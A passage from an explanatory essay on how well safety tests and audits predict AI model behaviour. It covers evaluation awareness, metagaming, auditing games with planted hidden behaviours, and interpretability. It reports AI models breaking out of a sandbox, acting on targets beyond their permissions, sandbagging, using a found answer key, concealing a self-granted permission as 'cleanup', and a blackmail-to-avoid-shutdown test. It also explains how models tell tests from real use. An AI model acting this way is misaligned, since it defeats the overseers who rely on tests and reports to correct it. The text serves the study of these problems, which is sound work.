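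OpenAI's tests also failed to predict that the long-running model would break out of its sandbox to post on GitHub. This time the company found the problem during limited, monitored use by its own staff, and suspended access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can reveal every problem in advance, so developers also need to monitor models closely and be able to stop them.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests, and says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. If that is right, tests of this kind measure something that carries over to ordinary work, which matters a great deal for the case for testing. But OpenAI gives no figures for behaviour in use before and after. Before restoring access, it also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that can pause a session, and gave users more control. Any of these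 changes could have reduced the number of incidents.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a shared machine, and failed only because the command timed out. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but the replay mainly tested the monitor, so it does not show that the model had become less inclined to break the rules.

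AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for suspending the model and publishing the details, but argues that the company treated the symptoms rather than the cause. He thinks the model puts finishing the task above its instructions and the user's obvious wishes, and that forgetting was at most a small part of the problem. He expects later models to get around the rules in ways that nobody has anticipated and that tests built from past incidents will therefore miss.

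His criticism is strongest when a developer trains a model against known incidents and then tests it on close copies of them. A good result could mean that the model has learned to respect limits, or only that it has learned to avoid those particular actions. OpenAI could tell which by keeping some incidents out of training and checking whether the model improves on those too. It took a small step in this direction in September 2026, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to specify which alignment tests it had built after training the model.

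One test of Astra drew on the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether the model acts on targets it doesn't have permission to act on. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. According to the revised card, observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

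### When tests stop a release

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra's clean result evidently did not guarantee one for the next model in the series.

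Nobody can check the decision the way OpenAI checked its forecasts, because an unreleased model has no record in public use. Banks have the same problem with credit scores. They learn which borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid.

The record of safety tests shows their misses more readily than their false alarms or successes. When tests miss a fault, as they did with GPT-4o, users find it. When tests raise a false alarm, the developer does not release the model, so public use cannot show that the alarm was false. Faults that developers fix before release do not appear in public use either. The misses in 2025 and 2026 therefore show that serious failures of testing happen, but not how often.

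Other evidence could still support or undermine the decision. An independent team could test GPT-6.1 Astra in different settings to see whether it oversteps only in OpenAI's tests. This would be worth doing because a flaw in one simulation caused a 21-fold error. OpenAI could also forecast how often the model will overstep in employees' work, then let a few employees use it under close monitoring and count how often it does. Employees' work differs from the public's, but this would at least compare a forecast with real behaviour.

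OpenAI could also run the same scope tests on models it has already released and see whether the ones with worse results overstepped more often in use. It would need several models, and it could not treat the scores as estimates of how often a model oversteps in real work. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases on the test drawn from the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI found that severe unwanted actions were rare in its employees' sessions. Unlike most real tasks, the test's tasks are chosen to make overstepping likely.

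Even a full record of what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done might not settle the matter, because a decision can be right when the feared harm would never have happened. If p is the probability of a serious incident, H the harm it would do and C the cost of holding the model back, then holding it back is worthwhile when

p × H > C.

If a release has a 5% chance of causing an incident 100 times as bad as a delay, OpenAI should wait, even though nothing would have gone wrong 19 times out of 20. Finding out whether 5% was a good estimate would take many such decisions, with the estimate written down each time.

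## What happens to the evidence when a system recognises the test?

Anyone who forecasts a model's behaviour from its tests assumes that it would act the same way in the same situation in real use. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Inspectors could have repeated the official test many times and still got clean results. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

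A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary work and behave differently in each, even though nobody programs it to. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", a term that does not imply the model is conscious.

Ordinary distribution shift, in which a system meets situations in use that differ from those in its tests, is easier to deal with. A clinic whose camera differs from those used in testing can test a retinal program on photographs from that camera. But if a model's behaviour depends on whether it classifies a situation as a test, developers who run more tests of the same kind learn only how it behaves in tests. Passing them puts no upper bound on its failure rate in situations it classifies as real.

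### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have anyway. Developers can read the model's written reasoning and can sometimes find signs of unspoken recognition in its activations. To learn whether recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, they have to compare how it behaves with and without that recognition.

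In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests when asked. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The question told the models that some of the transcripts came from tests, so the study did not show how often models consider that possibility during a task without being asked.

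Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) collect some later evidence on this in *The Evaluation Differential*. Anthropic used an interpretability tool that puts a model's activations into words, and found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, the model said that it might be in a test.

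OpenAI's figures for stated recognition are much higher. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations from OpenAI's Codex records.

OpenAI also tracks metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone grades or oversees the model, beyond what the task describes. OpenAI found very little of it in samples of ordinary traffic. The table collects these figures, and its second row comes from Infobae's account of the Codex study.

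| What researchers counted | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of recognition in Claude's activations | 26% of coding problems; 16% of destructive-action cases | Under 1% of conversations |
| Statements by six models that they were in a test | 57.0–83.7% of attempts | 4.6–23.5% of similar situations |
| Metagaming in written reasoning | 2.7–58.3% for the released o3 model, across three tests | About 0.01% of internal Codex conversations; about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies |

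The rows are not comparable with one another, and the last row also compares different models. Its real-use figures count only cases that a person confirmed after an automated flag, so the true rates could be higher. But within each row, models treat tests as tests far more often than they treat real work as a test.

The second row shows that in up to a quarter of the real situations, a model wrongly concluded that it was in a test. Hsu and Arnesen had chosen situations in which an agent meets a warning or an obstacle, and many safety tests consist of such situations. That probably explains most of the difference between this rate of false alarms and the tiny rates in general traffic.

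Models are recognising tests more often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an AI investigator examines the activations behind each transcript, and a judge then scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

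In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic barely estimates how recognising the test changed the model's choices. If recognition made Mythos 5.2 more careful in 43% of transcripts, the audit overstates how careful the model is, and if recognition made it careless, the audit understates it. Anthropic's guidance for Claude permits it to point out a suspected test but asks it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Readers of the audit can't tell how well the model follows this guidance.

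### Does recognition change what a model does?

The first good experimental evidence came from the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Training had sharply cut o3's covert actions but had also made the model more likely to recognise a test, so the researchers intervened in its reasoning. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and less common when they introduced such thoughts. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the model recognising the test. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement would remain in real use, where there are usually fewer signs of a test.

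Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it changed the model's activations, a technique called steering, instead of the written reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, explains the results in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic first looked for features that had become much more prominent during alignment training. Many related to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. When Anthropic turned down the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. On both measures, it moved towards its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

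Hobbhahn sees this as what we would expect if the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. That is the most natural reading, but a feature for suspicious content might also help a model detect suspicious requests. A model that has lost this ability could comply with a harmful request whether or not it recognises a test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to suppress test recognition without affecting ordinary caution.

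In Hsu and Arnesen's test, a model's results depended much more on what it thought the evaluation measured than on whether it thought it was being evaluated. When they told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its results did not change significantly. When they also told it what the evaluation measured, its results improved substantially if they named the true objective and got substantially worse if they named a false one.

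### Why models did better in real use than in the test

The test measures whether agents respect warnings. An agent working on a long task comes across a warning or restriction and has to decide whether to stop, ask or carry on. According to Infobae, all six models had lower success rates in the test than in comparable situations in Codex, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Most people who worry about evaluation awareness would expect models to respect more warnings in a test than in real work.

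The likely reason is that the models often misidentified the test. In some attempts, they took it for a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the model will read. A model that makes this mistake may ignore a genuine warning because it thinks the warning was planted and that ignoring it is the right answer. The models succeeded in 22.8% of the attempts where they made this guess, and in 61.3% of those where they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings. The success rate across all attempts was 46.1%.

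These percentages could mislead on their own. Some of the warnings may have been worded so oddly that they both looked like an attack and were hard to obey. The experiment in which Hsu and Arnesen told agents the objective makes that less likely to be the full explanation. A mismatch between the two sets of situations is harder to rule out, because the researchers could match them only approximately. If warnings in real work tend to be clearer than those in the test, models would respect them more often even if they never suspected anything. Six models are also too few for firm conclusions about models in general.

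OpenAI says that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remains useful for comparing models. However, the gap varies so much that the comparison can fail for a particular pair. If one model scores 50% with a gap of 37 points and another scores 55% with a gap of 10, the first would respect 87% of warnings in real use and the second only 65%. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so a developer could use that as a sign that a score needs checking.

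Capability scores can also be too high or too low. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found the answer key and used it, which made the model look better at research than it was. A model can also sandbag, or deliberately do badly. The released version of o3 sandbagged in 10.8% of samples in a test where it learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. A developer who knows only that a model recognises its tests therefore can't correct the scores by lowering them all.

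### Why metagaming increases during training

Developers do not set out to teach models about tests. To find where the habit comes from, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, before any safety training. Over this period, the model went from saying that someone might be testing its alignment in 2% of alignment tests to saying so in 20.6%, although none of its training tasks were about alignment. It never said this on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

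The broader category matters because a model can reason about graders without any clear belief about whether it is in training, in a test or in use. In one transcript, the model used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably. In others, it used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. Some of the reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in a test. The model can also be wrong about the grader, as in the warnings study.

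Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that longer reasoning was not enough to explain the increase, even though a model that writes more may mention everything more often. In a test where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

A more worrying explanation is that training rewards the habit directly, because a model that works out what the grader checks will often score higher. As training went on, o3 wrote more about "reward" and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader. In the sandbagging test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that either a high score or a low score would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only when a high score would block deployment, so that the model had something to gain by doing badly.

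A milder interpretation is that a more capable model understands more about its circumstances, including what a test is meant to measure. Some of the results fit this. In one test of whether the model hides a desire for power from a review board, it wrote more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it had started. The researchers also found none of the hostile personality that appears in emergent misalignment.

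These readings lead to different expectations about real use. A model that mainly optimises for its score may behave badly wherever it predicts that nobody is checking, while one that only understands exams better has no particular reason to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell which reading was right from the model's written reasoning, which often did not show why it took a misaligned action.

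The later safety training did not have a consistent effect either. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly between the end of this stage and the released model, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and sandbagging rose from 1.7% to the 10.8% mentioned above. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

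The last result looks like a success, but the figures would be the same whether the model learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons or learned to keep them only in tests like this one and to stop writing about the grader. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell the two cases apart. Training a model not to write about graders would not help, since the training could hide the reasoning without removing it.

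Turning real incidents into new tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, carries a similar risk. Developers can only use incidents they catch. If they then train a model until it passes those tests, they may favour one that behaves well where it expects someone to be watching.

### Restricting claims to what the test supports

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators measure the effect of the test itself and weaken their claims to match. They define the Evaluation Differential as

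ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour when the model does a set of tasks in a test-like setting, and P_D is its rate when the model does the same tasks in a setting like ordinary use. The tasks stay the same, which is how this differs from ordinary distribution shift. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model might have a large one for deception and none for arithmetic.

They also prove that an average score can't reveal the ED. A model that always behaves well in test-like settings and never does elsewhere would score 50% on an equal mixture of the two settings. A model that behaves well half the time everywhere would get the same score, but the first has an ED of 1 and the second an ED of 0. The proof is simple, because any average can hide a difference between groups. Most benchmarks are worse than this mixture because they contain only test-like settings, so the first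 model would score 100% and look like the better of the two.

How far an ED damages a claim depends on what the claim is.

| Effect on the claim | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The model is able to find this security hole" | The claim still holds, because it did so in the test |
| Degraded | "The model misleads users in 2% of cases" | A rough range for real use, or a limit on one side if the direction of the ED is known |
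| Inverted | "The model schemes in under 10% of cases", when tests suppress scheming | A claim about the test only; in real use the opposite may be true |
| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the ED | A weakened claim, with a note of what evidence is missing |

For the inverted case, suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer's limit for real use is 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the ED is −0.20, and the rate in real use is 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25, or 25%, which is above the limit.

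In the warnings study, the six models respected warnings less often in the test than in use, so a developer could claim that each model respects warnings at least as often in comparable real situations as it did in the test. This claim is weaker than an exact rate, but the evidence supports it. The evidence would not support the same claim about a seventh model that guessed the objective correctly.

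To estimate an ED, an auditor builds a test-like and an ordinary version of the same task, has independent people try to tell them apart, and runs the same version of the model on both. The auditor then removes suspected clues one at a time to see which matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied the idea only to published reports. They conclude that OpenAI and Apollo showed a fall in covert actions under the conditions tested, but that a claim about real use needs further evidence. They class claims about how well Claude codes in ordinary use as undetermined when those claims rest on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised the test, but did not report how well it coded on matching tasks in a setting like ordinary use.

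The proposal's weak point is that it needs an ordinary version of the task that the model takes for real. If an auditor can build one, a developer might as well use it as the main test. If the auditor can't, the ED remains unknown, as Vishwarupe and colleagues accept. This will happen most often with dangerous behaviours that have no ordinary version. The proposal is therefore more useful as a discipline for writing safety reports than as a way of finding out what a model will do. It also works for effects unrelated to recognition. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found that one measure of sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question.

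### When the subject wants to pass

More generally, passing a test of character reveals nothing about the character of anyone who can recognise the test and wants to pass it. An employer who leaves money on a desk to see whether a new cashier steals it will catch a careless thief, but a thief who suspects a trap will leave the money alone, just as an honest cashier would. This argument is close to Karnofsky's King Lear problem, but it applies even when the stakes are small.

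How much evidence a passed test provides depends on how reliably the model recognises tests. Suppose a deceptive model recognises each test with probability r, independently of the others, and misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise one. Its chance of passing n tests is rⁿ. If r is 0.9, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests, so 50 clean results would be strong evidence that the model is not deceptive in this way. If r is 0.999, it has a 95% chance of passing them all, so the same results would be almost no evidence of that. Real tests tend to share clues, so a model that recognises one is likely to recognise the next, and extra tests add less evidence than this formula suggests.

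A cautious deceiver could pass tests without recognising them. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a system that misbehaves only when it is sure that the situation is real. Making tests slightly more realistic would not expose such a system. Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real use look more like a test, so that the system could never be sure. This might prevent harm, though it wouldn't show that the system was trustworthy. It might also lead current models to ignore more warnings in real work, as they did in the warnings study when they suspected the wrong kind of test.

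The argument applies only to a system with both the ability and the motive to deceive. Current models clearly have some of the ability. The evidence of a lasting motive is much weaker, because a model that misreads a warnings test as a prompt-injection test is trying to give the right answer and failing. In 2025, OpenAI said it had no evidence that its released models could suddenly begin scheming in significantly harmful ways. But a model that had a motive to deceive and was good at recognising tests would produce little evidence of that motive, so test results can do little to rule one out.

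### What more realistic tests can do

A model can respond only to its input. If a test gives it exactly the same input as real use would, it can't tell the difference and will behave the same way, apart from chance variation. This is the main reason to think that testing can remain informative despite evaluation awareness. It also means that developers don't have to make models worse at recognising tests if they can make the tests realistic enough.

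OpenAI's simulated deployments come close to this for ordinary chat, because the model continues real conversations and nobody has to invent a scenario that might look staged. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in these simulations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools must be simulated too. OpenAI warns that as models improve, they get better at noticing inconsistent tool replies, artificial data and obstacles that seem deliberate. A new generation of models may therefore recognise a test that the previous one did not. Developers have to keep improving their tests to get evidence as good as before, and differences between an old model's results and a new one's may partly reflect which of them recognised the test.

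GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that because tests become more misleading over time, similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if recognising a test always made models look safer, but the warnings study shows that it can make them look worse. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the newer model behaves better or worse in use.

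The most promising response so far is OpenAI's, which has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This works well for common situations, such as an agent meeting a warning, because real examples are plentiful. It can't work for a chance to disable a company's security or take control of its computers, because there are hardly any real cases on record to compare with. A capable model would also have good reason to suspect a test if someone offered it such a chance. For a new model, even the gap in common situations is unknown until people start using it.

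## Would the tests find a hidden fault, and does looking inside the model help?

Suppose assessors spend weeks looking for a serious hidden fault in a new model, such as a tendency to deceive its users, and find nothing. How reassuring that is depends on their detection rate, the probability that they would find such a fault if the model had one.

Imagine that they assess 1,000 models, 100 of which have a fault, and never raise a false alarm. With a detection rate of 50%, they clear the 900 sound models and 50 of the faulty ones. A model they have cleared then has a 50 in 950 chance of being faulty, or 5.3%. In general, if p is the probability of a fault before the assessment and d is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is

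p(1 − d)/[p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

| Detection rate | Faulty models cleared, out of 100 | Chance that a cleared model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.11% |

People will disagree about the starting figure of 10%, because nobody knows how many past models had faults that were never found. They can still agree on how much a clean result should change their minds, because it multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − d whatever the starting odds. If the assessors wrongly flag a share f of sound models, the multiplier becomes (1 − d)/(1 − f). With a starting risk of 10%, a clean result from assessors who catch 90% of faults but also flag half of all sound models leaves a risk of 2.2%, compared with 1.1% if they flag no sound models. Assessors who flag every model catch every fault, but their results can't distinguish faulty models from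 sound ones.

A developer can't work out its detection rate from its past releases, because it would need to know about the faults its assessors missed.

### Planting faults to see who finds them

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and other people investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. The first team knows the fault, so it can count how often the investigators find it.

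In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams were also looking for the same fault, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would find a different one. In a separate exercise, investigators who could query the models but not look inside them could not identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

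Human investigators can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an investigator agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fix on an early idea, and the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test it. Another agent, which looks for bad behaviour in hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

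Repeating an audit does not always give a better estimate of the detection rate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in small medical prediction models. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. But the runs covered only 24 flawed models, and the three runs on each model always agreed, so the repeats did not improve the estimate. The 95% interval for the detection rate was 80% to 99%. If a model had a 10% chance of being flawed before the audit, a clean result would lower that chance to 2.2% at the lower limit and 0.11% at the upper one, a 20-fold difference.

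By the rule of three, showing a detection rate of at least 99% would require finding about 300 different planted faults without a miss, far more than any of these games used.

### What AuditBench found

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method on half and a stronger one on the rest. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

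The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model checked whether any was right. The team ran each combination of tool and target 16 times. The table shows some of the 13 set-ups, and its last column shows the result of the formula above for a starting risk of 10%.

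| Investigator's tools | Success rate | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Chat and varied prefilling | 51.6% | 5.1% |
| Chat and varied user sampling | 53.2% | 4.9% |
| Chat and varied text completion | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% | 7.9% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a second AI model writes a wide range of prompts for the target. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply, user sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion gives the target plain text to continue, without chat formatting.

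One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the target had to write users' messages, it wrote ones in which the users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

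White-box tools sometimes helped too. One set of investigators looking for a bias against AI regulation found it in one of 16 runs by chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to AI governance. They did better with two of the black-box tools, finding it in 15 runs with each. But on models trained more strongly against confessing, white-box tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

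Part of the trouble was that the investigators could miss a good clue. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder identified features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. More capable investigators might make better use of the same evidence.

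In other ways, the game was easier than a real audit. The investigator knew a behaviour had been planted, and it needed only one correct guess in ten. Real auditors have no answer key, so they would have to test all ten guesses. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted fault, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. Yet when the team steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigators wasted time on them.

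### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A detection rate from a game applies to natural faults only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. AuditBench shows that the way a fault gets into a model can greatly affect how hard it is to find. Across all tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time with models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

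Planted faults may be unusually easy to find because they come from narrow training, which changes a small part of the model and can leave clear traces in the activations. A fault that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out. Researchers also can't plant faults they haven't thought of.

Some natural faults are easier to find, though. Nobody trained GPT-4o to conceal its flattery in April 2025, and users noticed it within days. The games therefore probably understate how often auditors would find a fault that a model hasn't been trained to hide. But the target in AuditBench is a 2024 model trained on a few thousand examples of concealment, so the games probably overstate how often auditors would find a fault that a very capable model hides on purpose.

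A detection rate also depends on how the auditors set up their tools. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditor invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer, the target responds, and a judge scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. The researchers gave the auditor extra material and measured how the scores for reward hacking changed. In one pairing of auditor and target, transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase came from the benchmark's abstract, which was included to explain the transcripts. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3.

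The targets had not changed, so a developer could get a worrying or a reassuring result from the same model by changing the auditor's briefing. The experiment doesn't show whether the codebase made the scenarios more realistic and the targets better behaved, or kept the auditor from inventing situations that would elicit bad behaviour. Extra material had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, so the problem may be worse for some faults than others.

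### What access to a model's internals allows

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits because they work on any kind of model, expose few of the developer's secrets, and record what the system does. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit but does not settle when auditors need more access. Its claim that the results are sure to match behaviour in practice is too strong for a model that can distinguish an audit from real use.

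Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious audits need more than the ability to send a system inputs and read its outputs. Auditors with only this black-box access have to guess which inputs matter, and they often miss faults with unusual triggers. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because the filter would not stop someone who stole the model.

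Auditors who have the model's parameters can search for failures much more efficiently. They can calculate which small changes to the input would make a harmful reply more likely, then make those changes. They can also fine-tune the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability emerges, which helps against sandbagging. Casper and colleagues add that auditors should see the training data, the developer's own test results and details of how the system will be used. Anthropic's experience supports sharing the training data, since searching it and using interpretability tools did most to help its agents solve the 2025 game.

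Those tools work in several ways. In probing, researchers record a model's activations on many inputs with a known property, such as true and false statements, and fit a simple formula that predicts the property:

P(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the list of activations and w and b are numbers chosen to fit the examples. If the formula works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth. That doesn't show that the model uses the information. The heat of a laptop reveals how hard it is working, but the laptop's calculations don't depend on the heat.

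Steering tests whether an internal pattern affects behaviour. Researchers might subtract a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones to get a direction v. They then replace the activations a with a + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength of the change. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found a direction associated with refusal. Models refused much less when researchers removed this direction and more when they added it. Beckmann and colleagues first read the taxi model's position from its activations, then used steering to change that position.

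Tracing a computation goes further, aiming to find out how the model gets from its input to its answer. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study of models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle and use the circle for calendar arithmetic. To find the day four days after Friday, such a model can move four places round the circle. An engineer who has confirmed this can make predictions about every question of that type, just as one could after confirming the steps of a long-division circuit. So far, researchers have traced only small parts of what a large model does.

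### A refusal that looked different from inside

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In the scenario, an engineer plans to shut the model down, and the model learns that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The model refused on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Someone who saw only these outputs would have concluded that the model had behaved well.

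Anthropic then used a natural language autoencoder, the tool behind some of the previous section's figures on test recognition. It uses two copies of the model (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One learns to turn activations into a written description, and the other learns to turn that description back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activations are close to the originals, so the description has to preserve information about them.

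The descriptions for the blackmail scenario included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model recognized the test in more than 5% of cases, though in most of them the model almost never said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

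Because the model probably suspected a test, its refusal is weaker evidence of good character. That doesn't mean it would have blackmailed a real engineer. To find out, Anthropic would have to change the model's belief that it was being tested and observe what the model does, as in the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How system cards use white-box evidence

Anthropic's system cards for later models also use evidence from inside the models to interpret misconduct. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from the card for Mythos Preview. An early version of the model inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and the written description of its activations was "cleanup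 to avoid detection".

The actions alone would not have revealed the motive, because a confused model and a deceptive one could both have deleted the code. Anthropic was fairly confident that Mythos Preview was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden goal. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its analyses of the model's internals indicated that the model knew certain reckless or destructive actions were wrong while taking them.

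In late 2026, Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 also used the model's activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company thinks this has become more urgent. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read only what they write will catch fewer problems.

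Outsiders can't repeat these analyses without access to the model, so readers of the Mythos cards have to trust Anthropic's choice of which activations to examine and which descriptions to quote. Casper and colleagues recommend that audit reports at least state what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

### Why an internal explanation can still be wrong

A network can fit more than one explanation, as its behaviour can fit more than one mechanism. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect lies, using examples in which the lies, and only the lies, come from fictional dialogue. The probe may have learned to detect fiction instead, and it will get a perfect score on those examples either way. The feature for suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similarly ambiguous.

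Intervening on a model helps researchers learn what its components do, but it can miss a component's role. Suppose either of two components is enough to make the model refuse a request. If researchers switch off one at a time, the model still refuses, so they may conclude that neither component has anything to do with refusal. They would have to switch off both at once to discover their role, and a network with thousands of components has far too many combinations to try.

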